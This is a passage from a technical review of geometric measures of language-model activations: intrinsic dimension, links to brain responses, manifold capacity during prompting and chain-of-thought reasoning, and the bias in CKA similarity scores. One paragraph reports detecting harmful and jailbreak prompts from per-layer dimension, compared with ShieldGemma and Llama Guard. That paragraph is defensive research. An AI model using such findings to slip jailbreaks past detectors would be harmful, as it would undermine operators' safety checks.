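The estimate also depends on scale. At very short distances, noise makes a circle look two-dimensional, and at long distances the circle's curvature distorts the estimate. The GRIDE estimator therefore compares the distances to the $k$-th and $2k$-th neighbours, and researchers look for a range of $k$ over which the estimate is stable. With $k=1$, GRIDE is the same as TwoNN.

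### The peak in five models

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, applied GRIDE to activations from OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. All five models have 32 layers and activation vectors of 4,096 numbers. The inputs were 20-word passages, 50,000 each from books, Wikipedia and The Pile, in batches of 10,000. Each passage contributed one point per layer, the activation vector of its last token, because only that token can draw on the whole passage.

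The estimates were in the tens, far below 4,096. In four of the models, a phase of high dimension began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. In all five, the dimension rose again near the last layers, and in OLMo this second peak was as high as the first.

Two controls show that the architecture alone does not produce the peak. Shuffling the words of each source before cutting it into passages kept the dimension low in every layer. In Pythia, the peak was absent before training and grew during training.

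Around the peak, probes became less accurate at recovering a sentence's length or detecting a particular word. Their accuracy at detecting swapped words, an out-of-place word or two clauses in the wrong order reached or nearly reached its maximum within the peak. The performance of classifiers for film-review sentiment and toxic comments also levelled off there. In OPT, both the peak and these changes came in later layers. This is better evidence of a link than their agreement in the other four models, where each might occur at a typical depth without being linked.

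To compare layers and models, the team took each passage's nearest neighbour in one set of activations and found that neighbour's rank by distance in another. If $r_{ij}$ is the rank of passage $j$ among the neighbours of $i$, the score for $N$ passages is

$$\Delta(A\to B) = \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i,j:\;r^A_{ij}=1} r^B_{ij}$$

A score near 0 means neighbours in $A$ are also neighbours in $B$, and a score near 1 means $A$ gives no information about neighbours in $B$. Peak layers predicted neighbours in the first layer poorly but predicted neighbours at the peaks of other models well. Some pairs of layers outside the peak also matched well.

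The link between the peak and language-modelling quality is weaker. The measure of quality was surprisal, which is the same as the loss in Xu's ablation tests, so lower is better. Across 15 combinations of model and text source, models with an earlier peak had lower surprisal (a rank correlation of 0.65, $p=0.01$). A higher peak also went with lower surprisal, but not significantly (−0.46, $p=0.09$). The 15 points come from only five models, and OPT has the three latest peaks, so the first correlation may depend heavily on OPT.

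Dimension also differs between kinds of sentence. In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found higher estimates for grammatically more complex text in six models. For example, sentences with subordinate clauses had higher estimates than sentences that joined clauses with "and", and ambiguous sentences had higher estimates than unambiguous ones. The layers where these differences appeared varied with the construction.

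### Why the estimate is not the true dimension

In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) conclude that estimates of intrinsic dimension don't track the true dimension, even in relative terms. They point out that nearly all network layers are Lipschitz functions, meaning that they stretch distances by at most a fixed factor. Such functions cannot raise the dimension of their input; they can bend or flatten a line, for example, but cannot turn it into a filled square. The true dimension can therefore only stay the same or fall from layer to layer, yet the estimates for language models rise in the early layers. Schulte and Rügamer also show that the estimates are far too low when the true dimension is high.

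The mismatch is more extreme for language because there are only finitely many 20-word passages. Their activations in any layer are therefore a finite set of points, which has dimension zero.

The peak can still reflect a real change in the distances between activations. Suppose a ribbon is one metre long and a tenth of a millimetre wide, with sample points about a centimetre apart. An estimator will find one dimension, because the width is too small to affect which points are neighbours. If a layer stretches the width to a metre, the estimate rises to two, although the ribbon was already two-dimensional. On this reading, the peak marks the layers where the largest number of directions have enough variation to affect the distances between neighbouring passages. This is a weaker claim than saying that the peak counts the model's abstract features.

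The choice of final words can also change the estimated dimension. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compared 10,000 passages ending in nouns with 10,000 ending in prepositions. In Qwen3-8B, the noun group had the higher dimension in nearly every layer. When both groups had 25 different final words, with 400 passages per word, the preposition group had the higher dimension.

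They explain this by asking which passages are neighbours. Passages ending in the same word tend to lie close together. With $N$ passages and $n$ different final words, each word has $m=N/n$ passages. If the estimator looks only at the nearest $k$ neighbours and $k$ is below $m$, it can stay within one word and measure how that word varies with context. Once $k$ reaches $m$, at least one neighbour must end in a different word, and the estimate starts to reflect the vocabulary as a whole. The switch therefore begins at

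$$n = \frac{N}{k}$$

For 10,000 passages and $k=128$, the switch comes at about 78 words. The results matched this formula at all six values of $k$, from 16 to 512. Adding nouns lowered the estimate up to the switch and raised it after that. The original comparison had an average of about 4 passages per noun and 233 per preposition, so the two estimates measured different things.

This complicates comparisons between layers, but it does not account for the result of the shuffling control in the study of five models, because shuffling preserved how often each word occurred. In the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B, almost all of a passage's nearest neighbours ended in the same word. By the last layers, this share had fallen to between 20 and 40 percent for the most varied sets of nouns. Part of any change in dimension with depth may therefore reflect a change in which passages are neighbours.

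### Predicting brain responses

Researchers can predict a person's brain activity from a language model's activations on the same words, and middle layers usually predict it best. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, tested whether dimension accounts for this. Three people listened to 20 hours of podcasts in a scanner, and a linear model predicted the signal in each small volume of brain from one layer at a time. The table shows the correlation across layers between a layer's dimension and its accuracy at predicting brain activity.

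| Measure of dimension | OPT 125M | OPT 1.3B | OPT 13B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension (GRIDE) | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Principal components for 99% of variance | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Participation ratio | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.85 | −0.05 |

Counting principal components worked about as well as the nonlinear estimate. The participation ratio failed in Pythia, possibly because of an outsized direction like the ones Delisle and Tan found.

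High correlations of this kind are easy to get. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so 32 layers provide far fewer than 32 independent data points. Any two quantities that rise and then fall with depth will also correlate, and synergy between attention heads, for instance, peaks in the middle layers too. The training results are stronger evidence, because in Pythia the layer with the highest dimension moved during training and settled at the layer that best predicted brain activity.

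Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, extended the work to nine models, three of them speech models, and to electrodes on the surface of the brain. Across all layers of all models, intrinsic dimension correlated with accuracy at 0.72 for the scans and 0.43 for the electrodes. They tested the rival idea that layers predict the brain because they predict the next word. Once their analysis of the scans included dimension, a layer's surprisal added nothing. Linear measures of dimension gave weaker results this time.

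Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello then tested whether high dimension causes a layer to predict brain scans well. Training one layer of a speech model to predict the scans better raised both its dimension and the amount of meaning that probes could read from it. But random features with high dimension, which had learned nothing about language, predicted the scans poorly. Their accuracy levelled off at a correlation of about 0.04 even when the dimension exceeded 150, while layers of trained models with a lower dimension exceeded 0.1. The researchers conclude that high dimension is a by-product of learning rich features and does not itself make a layer resemble the brain.

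### Dimension within a single prompt

The studies above used one point per text. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) used one point per token and estimated a separate intrinsic dimension for each of 2,244 prompts of 1,024 tokens. They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B, and again found a peak in the early-to-middle layers. Unlike in the studies above, shuffling the tokens made the peak higher.

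The two results are compatible because they come from different kinds of data points. Tokens in a coherent prompt share a subject, which limits how they vary, and shuffling removes that limit. Last tokens from thousands of unrelated passages share little to begin with, and they vary mostly because each passage has its own grammar and meaning, which shuffling destroys. A dimension estimate therefore cannot be interpreted until the researcher specifies what each row of the activity matrix represents.

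The relation to surprisal also reverses. Models with higher peaks tended to predict text slightly better, but for a single model, prompts with a higher dimension were harder to predict. Viswanathan and colleagues found this positive correlation in all four models, starting in the early layers. Their explanation begins at the output. A model that is considering many possible next words needs more dimensions to represent its options. In a simplified case where every probability distribution over $D$ words is equally likely, the average entropy of the prediction is

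$$\sum_{j=2}^{D}\frac{1}{j} \approx \ln D - 0.42$$

That is about 1.9 nats for 10 words and 4.2 for 100. In Llama, the dimension of the output scores had a correlation of 0.6 with the entropy of the predictions, so the two are only moderately related.

They also tried to detect harmful prompts before the model answers. They gave a linear classifier the dimension at every layer of Llama, and compared it with two safety models and with a classifier that used the entropy of the next-word predictions decoded from each layer. The table gives the percentage of prompts each method classified correctly in three public data sets.

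| Data set | ShieldGemma | Llama Guard | Entropy by layer | Dimension by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 58 | 64 | 96 | 94 |
| Jailbreak | 52 | 53 | 65 | 92 |
| Attack | 67 | 80 | 98 | 90 |

The comparison with the safety models is uneven, because both classifiers were trained on examples from the data set they were tested on. In the third set, the harmless prompts came from The Pile, so a classifier could succeed by recognising the source of a text. Entropy is the more useful baseline, and dimension beat it in one of the three sets. That advantage disappeared for jailbreak prompts of 100 to 500 tokens, where accuracy was 59–68 percent with dimension and 88–98 percent with entropy. The paper does not report results for a probe trained on the activations themselves, which would be the obvious feature-level comparison.

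### Correcting for small samples

The participation ratio is too low when there are few inputs. To see why, suppose that all $P$ activation vectors have the same squared length $c$ after the average has been subtracted, and let $K_{ij}$ be the dot product of inputs $i$ and $j$. The participation ratio is then $c^2$ divided by the average of $K_{ij}^2$ over all pairs. For two different inputs, this average is $c^2/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the true participation ratio. But the pairs include each input with itself, for which $K_{ii}^2=c^2$, and these make up a share $1/P$ of the total. Recording only $Q$ units out of a larger population has the same effect, so

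$$\frac{1}{\text{PR}} \approx \frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{Q}+\frac{1}{\gamma}$$

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) derived this formula and a correction to it. With 200 stimuli and 100 neurons, the formula gives only 28.6 when the true dimension is 50. The correction leaves out every product in which a stimulus or neuron appears twice by coincidence. In simulations with 50 dimensions and added noise, the corrected formula gave the right value over a wide range of sample sizes, with a slight error in very small samples.

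They tested the corrected estimate on recordings from the visual systems of mice, monkeys and people, made with imaging, electrodes and brain scans. The true dimension of such data is unknown, so they checked whether the estimate changed when they discarded some of the stimuli or cells. The corrected estimate stayed nearly constant in all four data sets, while the ordinary one changed with the number of stimuli and the number of cells.

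For a language model, all 4,096 units are available and only the inputs are limited. Chun and colleagues used up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages with Llama 3, and as expected, correcting for the limited inputs accounted for nearly all of the change in the estimate. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected estimate was far too low in every layer but had roughly the right profile, rising towards the middle layers and then falling. The bias therefore flattens the peak but does not create it. With 48 sentences, the formula would give estimates of 24 and 38 for true values of 50 and 200.

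This middle-layer peak in a linear measure seems to contradict the middle-layer drop that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found, but the two studies again used different rows. The study that found the peak compared the last tokens of separate sentences, while Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared all the tokens of one text, including the opening marker, whose vector is huge.

Nearest-neighbour estimates have a different weakness, which is sensitivity to noise. In a simulation by Chun and colleagues, noise made TwoNN overestimate the dimension considerably. A version of their own correction that uses only nearby points came close to the true value, and it also gave a much lower dimension than TwoNN in recordings from a monkey's visual cortex.

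### How many directions reach the output

Dimension can also describe how a network responds to small changes. A layer's Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number is changed slightly. Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers shows how a small change in one layer affects the network's output, and the effective rank of the product estimates how many independent directions of change still have an effect there.

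*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) reports the effective rank for three models. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was about 436 for the last layer alone but only 6.7 for all 32 layers together. In Gemma 4 E4B, it fell to 5.9 over 42 layers. In OLMo 3 7B before training, it fell from about 4,006 for the last layer alone to 326 for the whole network, so some narrowing exists before training. Training reduced the whole-network figure by a further factor of about eight, to about 42.

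This rank has no peak in the middle layers because it concerns which small changes still matter at the end of the model, while the dimensionality peak concerns how widely activations vary across texts. The calculation also treats each token in isolation, so it leaves out what attention brings in from other positions, which is a large part of how a model builds up the meaning of a passage.

### What one number per layer adds

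Dimension can be estimated without labels, and the estimates peaked at a similar stage of processing in five models. Probes in the same study also located that stage and identified what changed there. Their accuracy on grammar and meaning stayed high in later layers, where the dimension had fallen, so high dimension is not necessary for keeping this information available. At most, it marks where the model first computes the information. Higher dimension is also not better in itself, since researchers have linked low dimension in vision to categories that are easier to separate.

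None of these studies compared dimension with statistics from sparse autoencoders, such as how many features are active across the inputs. These counts would not replace intrinsic dimension, because a sparse autoencoder can spread a one-dimensional curve over dozens of features. This suggests measuring the intrinsic dimension of single concepts instead of whole layers. If the estimate for the days of the week were 1, for example, a researcher could infer that seven features for the days belong to one curve.

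Cheng and colleagues suggested that future work test causality by removing layers or restricting their dimension. One such test would keep only the leading principal components of a layer's activations, run the rest of the model, and measure which abilities decline. If the peak matters for grammar and meaning, restricting the peak layers should damage those abilities more than removing the same share of variance from other layers. The test would be imperfect because removing linear directions need not change the intrinsic dimension.

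Existing interventions come close. Fernando and Guitchounts removed the part of the Jacobians that feeds one direction into another, while preserving the eigenvalues. This raised the effective rank in Llama from 7.1 to 45.4, but they changed only the linear approximation, so there was no text to examine. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prevented the opening marker's vector from growing, attention heads stopped concentrating on that marker, but this is a change in the model's internal behaviour and concerns only one token. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that partly relaxing the rigidity of the same kind of vector improved performance. Xu found that, for single attention heads, the participation ratio poorly predicted whether ablation would do damage.

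*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It had a model infer a word from a description after seeing examples, and either kept only a chosen subspace of the activations or removed that subspace, varying its number of dimensions. Performance rose as more dimensions were kept and fell as more were removed. At a size chosen by a permutation test, keeping only the subspace preserved nearly all of the model's performance in most layers, while keeping random subspaces preserved far less. Behaviour therefore depended on which dimensions were kept or removed as well as on how many, and a single count per layer records only how many.

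## How separable a model's categories are during prompting and reasoning

Manifold capacity measures how well a layer's activations divide into categories, such as joyful and angry sentences, whereas dimension estimates describe all the activations together. It is the largest number of categories per dimension that a linear readout can split into two groups. In language models, worked examples in the prompt raise capacity, and capacity for an intermediate answer peaks just before the model writes that answer. Variation unrelated to the category can lower capacity while probe accuracy, another measure of separability, stays high. Neither of the two main studies of language models edited activations to test whether this difference between the measures affects what a model does.

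### Splitting points at random

Suppose a layer represents $P$ categories as single points in $N$ dimensions, and each category gets a label of +1 or −1 at random. A linear readout succeeds if some weighted sum of the units is positive for every +1 point and negative for every −1 point. Cover's counting theorem gives the probability that such weights exist, provided the points have no special alignment:

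$$\Pr(\text{separable}) = \frac{1}{2^{P-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{P-1}{k}$$

This probability is also the chance of getting fewer than $N$ heads in $P-1$ coin flips, so it is exactly one half when $P=2N$. With 100 dimensions, a readout can split 150 points almost always, 200 points half the time, and 250 points less than 0.1 percent of the time. The capacity for single points is therefore 2 per dimension.

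### From points to clouds

Real categories are clouds of points, and the readout has to put each whole cloud on one side of its boundary. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) calculates how much this lowers capacity. In the worst case, each cloud extends without limit in $D$ directions. The readout's weights must then be orthogonal to all $PD$ directions, which leaves $N-PD$ dimensions for separating the centres. A readout can separate two points per dimension, so $P=2(N-PD)$, which gives a capacity of $P/N=1/(D+\tfrac12)$. For $D=10$, 100 dimensions can separate only 9 or 10 categories, compared with 200 single points.

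Clouds of limited size fall between these extremes. The separating boundary with the widest margin depends on at most one point from each cloud, called its anchor point, which may lie between recorded points. The anchor moves when the other clouds move or change labels. The radius $R$ is the typical distance of the anchor from the cloud's centre, divided by the centre's distance from the origin. The dimension $D$ measures how many directions the anchors spread over. When $D$ is above about 5, the capacity $\alpha$ is approximately

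$$\frac{1}{\alpha} \approx (1+\kappa^2)\,\Phi(\kappa)+\kappa\,\phi(\kappa), \qquad \kappa=\frac{R\sqrt{D}}{\sqrt{1+R^2}}$$

where $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $\kappa$, and $\phi$ is its density there. The table gives some values.

| Radius | Dimension | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 2 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 0.114 |
| 1.4 | 20 | 0.070 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 0.031 |
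| 1.4 | 80 | 0.019 |

The formula assumes that the clouds have unrelated positions and orientations. If their centres are correlated, some clouds bunch together, and a random labelling will often give clouds in the same bunch different labels. This lowers capacity, although correlated centres can help in a task that gives every cloud in a bunch the same label.

### Capacity in image networks

*Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) applied the theory to three image classifiers, using photographs from 50 categories and recording 4,096 units in each layer. To check the theory, the researchers also measured capacity directly. They projected the activations onto a random set of $n$ dimensions, labelled the categories at random, and tested whether a readout could separate them. Capacity is 50 divided by the $n$ at which the readout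 succeeds for half of the labellings. The direct measurements agreed well with the theory.

Capacity rose through the layers of all three networks, mostly near the end. In AlexNet, the dimension for the most typical photographs fell from above 80 in the pixels to about 20 in the last feature layer, and the radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. In the table, these two changes together raise capacity from 0.019 to 0.114. The drop in dimension alone would raise it to 0.070 and the drop in radius alone to 0.031, which fits Cohen and colleagues' conclusion that dimension mattered more. Correlations between centres also fell. An untrained network improved very little, and capacity stayed low in every layer when the team shuffled photographs between categories.

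They then altered the geometry directly and found that enlarging each cloud around its centre lowered capacity, while randomising the centres raised it. This confirms that the geometry determines capacity. They did not feed the altered activations through the remaining layers, so these results do not show that capacity determines the network's answers.

### Replacing random labels with a task

Most tasks use particular labels, not random ones. *Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations* (Chou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version of the theory, called GLUE, that does not assume random labels or simple Gaussian correlations between clouds. GLUE also includes the alignment between the clouds' axes of variation. Its capacity estimates matched direct measurements in brain recordings, where the earlier formulas often failed.

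For two categories, the task-based capacity is $2/N^*$, where $N^*$ is roughly the number of random dimensions needed to separate them. This capacity can exceed 2, the maximum in the other version, so values from the two versions are not directly comparable. For example, two categories that are single points on exactly opposite sides of the origin have a capacity of 4.

### How prompts change capacity

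A language model can classify sentences after reading either an instruction or a few solved examples. In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) asked whether these two kinds of prompt change the model's activations in the same way. They used the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, which had no instruction tuning. Another language model wrote the test sentences, each of which had one of five sentiments, one of five topics and one of five intents. The sentiments were joy, sadness, fear, anger and surprise, with 100 test sentences for each.

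The instruction prompt listed the categories. The example prompts contained 1 to 40 labelled sentences. In some example prompts, the team replaced the category names with letters or consistently swapped them, so that joyful sentences had the label "Anger". The team also tested soft prompts, which are trained vectors placed before the input.

Capacity here measures how easily a readout can separate one category from the other four. The team measured it for the average activation over the sentence's own tokens and for the activation at the prompt's last token, from which the model produces its answer. The table compares the sentiment results, and the baseline for capacity is a prompt containing only the sentence.

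| Prompt | Capacity, sentence tokens | Capacity, last token | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Little change | Raised | Better than with five or fewer examples |
| Correct examples | Raised in early and middle layers | Raised most | Better than instruction with more than five |
| Swapped names | Similar to correct examples | Similar to correct examples | Low |
| Letters as names | Similar to correct examples | Much lower than with correct examples | Needs more examples |
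| Soft prompt | No rise in early layers | Between instruction and correct examples | Better than with examples |

The example sentences changed how the model represented a new sentence, but their labels had little effect on that representation. Examples of one task also raised sentence-level capacity for the other two. But at the last token, in the later layers, more examples of one task lowered capacity for the others.

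Capacity was often a poor guide to accuracy. Soft prompts gave higher accuracy than examples but lower capacity at the last token. With five examples, accuracy ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6 depending on the examples used, while capacity hardly changed in any layer. Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that the model had separated the categories in the low-accuracy runs, but its final layer, which turns activations into scores for words, did not use the separation properly.

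This is plausible, but the scoring method suggests that some of the failures had a simple cause. An answer counted as correct only if the first token of the right category name had the highest score in the vocabulary. Giving the same category every time would yield an accuracy of 0.2, so an accuracy below 0.1 suggests that the model often produced words that were not category names.

The study also did not train probes on the same activations, though it suggests doing so in future work. Its results show that good separability does not guarantee good answers. A probe that classified the sentences well in the failed runs would support the same conclusion, so the results do not show that measuring capacity was necessary to reach it.

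### Capacity during a chain of reasoning

Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured how capacity changed as a model wrote out its reasoning. The main task was to evaluate nested logical expressions such as "(True and False) or (True xor True)". Each expression had 31 operations arranged in a tree, with the answers of two child operations feeding into each parent. Ministral 3 8B Reasoning got the final answer right for 99.2 percent of 256 expressions when it worked step by step, but for only 59 percent when it had to answer immediately.

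The model wrote a header, a logic line and a result line for every operation. The researchers recorded activations at the last token of the header, the last token of the marker that opens the logic line, and the last token of the marker that opens the result line, just before the model writes "True" or "False". At any of these tokens, they could group the 256 activations by the correct answer to any operation, including one the model had already finished or not yet reached. They then calculated capacity in four steps.

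1. Multiply each activation by +1 if the chosen operation's answer is true and by −1 if it is false.
2. Form the cone of all sums of these signed activations with nonnegative weights.
3. Draw a random vector with standard normal entries, and find the closest point to it in the cone.
4. Average the squared length of this closest point over many draws to get $N^*$, and divide 2 by the result.

If the two categories are well separated, the signed activations all point in similar directions, so the cone is narrow, $N^*$ is small and capacity is high. With random labels, Cover's theorem implies an $N^*$ of about 128 for 256 activations, so the baseline capacity is about 0.016.

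In layer 20, capacity for an operation began to rise as the model started work on it and peaked just before the answer. It then fell close to the baseline and rose again, though less, when the model used the answer to solve the parent operation. The initial rise started in layers 13 to 15 and spread to the other layers by the result line. Afterwards, the answer stayed separable only in the early layers.

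The accuracy of ordinary linear probes peaked at the same moment as capacity but declined much more slowly. It stayed above 90 percent while the model worked on the next two operations, when capacity was already near the baseline. Chun, Polo and Chung interpret this as a difference between keeping information and having it ready for use. They propose that the model makes an answer separable only when the answer is needed, which keeps the activations low-dimensional. Both dimension estimates stayed around 10 throughout, but all the texts followed one template, which could also keep the dimension low.

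The same rise and fall appeared in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b, and when Ministral checked descriptions of applicants against criteria such as age and income. It also appeared when the model wrote its reasoning about applicants in ordinary sentences, so the fixed format did not cause it.

A child's capacity might rise a second time during the parent operation only because the model is about to write the child's answer again. To test this, the researchers had the model leave the child answers out of the parent's logic line and, in a stricter version, replace the whole line with asterisks. The second rise remained. Part of it could still come from the parent's answer, because an input to "and" or "or" matches the output three times in four if both inputs are equally often true and false. But the researchers found consistent and different directions for left and right children, which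 suggests that the model represented both.

### When capacity and probe accuracy diverge

A probe can use only the best direction in the whole layer. Capacity measures how well the categories stay separable after a random reduction in dimensions, so variation in the other directions lowers it. *Representational learning by optimization of neural manifolds in an olfactory memory network* (2026), which applies GLUE to brain recordings, likewise distinguishes capacity from the best decoder with access to every neuron.

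Suppose each of 256 activations has a component of +1 or −1 along one direction, depending on its category, plus random variation spread evenly over 4,000 dimensions. If the random part has length 1, about six random dimensions are enough to separate the categories, so capacity is about 0.3. If it has length 10, separation takes about 80 dimensions and capacity falls to 0.025, close to the baseline for random labels. A probe trained on 200 of the activations would be almost perfect in both cases.

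Capacity could therefore fall after each answer because other content grows as the model moves to the next operation, even if the answer's own component stays the same. This would be a simpler explanation than the model storing the answer away. The researchers found that the directions separating an operation's answers were mostly at right angles between solving and recall, so the representation does change, but they did not measure how much of the fall was due to this change and how much to other variation. A statistic that takes much less computation, the distance between the two category averages divided by the spread within each category, would also fall tenfold in the example. The researchers do not report comparing capacity with it.

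It is also unclear whether capacity or probe accuracy better reflects what the model can use. Later layers are trained, so they may read exactly the direction that a probe finds. If so, an answer with low capacity and high probe accuracy is as available to the model as any other.

Capacity has two practical advantages over probe accuracy. It requires no choice of training method or train/test split, and it can keep changing after probe accuracy has reached 100 percent. Used together, the two measures can show where a failure occurs. A gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's own accuracy indicates a poor readout, while the number of dimensions needed for separation shows how robust the representation is. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) combined both with other measures to study grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it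 does well on new ones. The representation improved gradually even while test accuracy was low, and the final readout was biased towards the training examples.

### What the labels assume

Like a linear probe, capacity needs labelled categories. It also treats the activations for each label as one cloud that a flat boundary should separate, so it can miss a category that depends on exactly one of two units being on.

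Capacity also depends on the sample. An unstructured category with $M$ points has a capacity of $2/M$, so adding examples can lower the value without any change in the network. Comparisons therefore require equal numbers of examples and similar variety within each category. Mistakes also affect capacity more than accuracy, because every point has to be on the correct side. One mislabelled activation in 256 lowers a probe's accuracy by less than half a percentage point, but it can greatly increase the number of dimensions needed for separation.

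The model's mistakes also lower capacity. The researchers grouped activations by the correct answer, so an activation that represents a wrong answer will tend to lie on the wrong side of the boundary between groups. In the version with asterisks, capacity was higher for operations that the model solved more accurately. Since mistakes could produce this correlation, it does not show that separability made the model more accurate.

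### Whether the geometry affects behaviour

Both language-model studies changed prompts and observed activations. A prompt changes many things besides capacity, so neither study can show that the geometry caused the answers. Chun, Polo and Chung also report a correlation of 0.723 between how strongly the parent operation attends to a child's result and the child's capacity. They measured capacity at the end of the parent's logic line, where attention could already have brought the answer, so the high capacity may be a result of attention rather than a reason for it.

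An intervention could separate capacity from what a probe measures. At the token where the model recalls a child's answer, a researcher could add random variation at right angles to the direction that separates true from false. This would lower capacity but leave the component along that direction unchanged, so a probe for the answer would still work. If the model depends on high capacity, this should cause more mistakes on the parent operation than adding the same amount of variation at a token where the model does not need the answer. Removing only the component along the true-false direction would test whether the model uses that direction.

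## Representational similarity and the claim that models converge

Representational similarity is the extent to which two systems agree about which inputs are alike. Researchers can measure it without matching the systems' units, so they can compare networks of different sizes, or a language model with an image model. It is best known as evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. Some similarity scores are high even for unrelated networks, and in 2026 several teams reanalysed the evidence with corrections. Image and language models agree about broad categories far more than expected by chance. Researchers still disagree about whether the overall geometry of the models' representations converges as the models grow, and the result depends on which layers researchers compare and how they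 treat extreme activation values.

### Comparing distances between inputs

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. In *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini wanted to test computational models against brain recordings, but nobody knew which unit of a model corresponded to which recorded cell or region. RSA avoids this problem in two steps.

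1. Within each system, measure the distance between the activity patterns for every pair of inputs.
2. Correlate the two systems' lists of distances.

In this example, network A has two units, network B has one, and both receive the same three inputs.

| Input | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B, unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Car | 0 | 4 | 2 |

In network A, the distance is 3 between cat and dog, 4 between cat and car, and 5 between dog and car. In network B, the distances for the same pairs are 1, 2 and 3. The order of the pairs is the same in both networks, so the rank correlation is 1. Three distances would fall into the same order by chance one time in six, so real studies need more inputs. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* uses 24 objects, which give 276 distances, and compares brain scans, electrical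 recordings and network layers by rank correlation.

*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the table of distances as a summary of which distinctions a system emphasises. Reordering the units, rotating all the activations together or adding the same vector to each of them leaves the distances unchanged. Multiplying every activation by the same number changes the distances but not their order. Stretching a single unit can change the order. Doubling the output of unit 1 in A changes the distances to 6, 4 and 7.2 and lowers the rank correlation with B to 0.5, even though the next layer could undo the change by halving its weights on that unit.

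Centered kernel alignment (CKA) works from the activity matrices directly. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing networks. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two networks' activity matrices for the same $n$ inputs, with each unit's mean subtracted. Linear CKA is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\;\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

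where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances, up to a constant factor, between every unit in one network and every unit in the other. The denominator makes the score 1 when the two geometries are identical.

The example has a CKA of 0.96. It is below 1 because A's three points form a triangle and B's lie on a line, a difference that does not affect the rank correlation. Rotations, shifts and uniform scaling do not change CKA, but *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) points out that other linear transformations can. Doubling unit 1 in A lowers the CKA to 0.81.

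### High scores with nothing in common

CKA can also be written as a comparison of two $n$-by-$n$ tables, $K=XX^\top$ and $L=YY^\top$, which hold the dot products between the activation vectors of every pair of inputs. This form shows why CKA is biased upward. Suppose two networks produce independent random activations and have many more units than inputs. In each network, the activation vectors of any two different inputs are nearly at right angles, so the off-diagonal entries of the table are small compared with the diagonal entries, which compare each input with itself. The two tables therefore look alike, and CKA is high even though the activations are unrelated.

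Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average score when the inputs of one network are paired at random with those of the other:

$$\text{chance CKA}=\frac{\sqrt{\text{PR}_A\,\text{PR}_B}}{n-1}$$

Here PR is the participation ratio of each network's recorded activations. For random activations with $p$ units and $n$ inputs, the sample-size formula in the section on dimensionality gives $1/\text{PR}\approx 1/p+1/n$, so chance CKA is about $p/(p+n)$. With 4,096 units, that is 0.80 for 1,000 inputs, 0.29 for 10,000 and 0.04 for 100,000.

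Activations in trained networks usually vary along far fewer directions than there are units, which makes the bias smaller. If both participation ratios are 50, chance CKA with 1,000 inputs is 0.05. The bias therefore depends on effective dimension, which differs between layers and between models.

Debiasing removes the diagonal entries. If $k_i$ and $l_i$ are the sums of row $i$ in the two tables without the diagonal, and $k$ and $l$ are the totals, the corrected measure of overlap is

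$$S(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\sum_{i\ne j}K_{ij}L_{ij}+\frac{k\,l}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\sum_i k_i l_i\right]$$

The last two terms replace the subtraction of means. Debiased CKA is $S(K,L)/\sqrt{S(K,K)\,S(L,L)}$. Under random pairing it averages exactly zero, and with 1,000 inputs it typically deviates from zero by only 0.0014. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy et al., 2024) proposed a correction of this kind.

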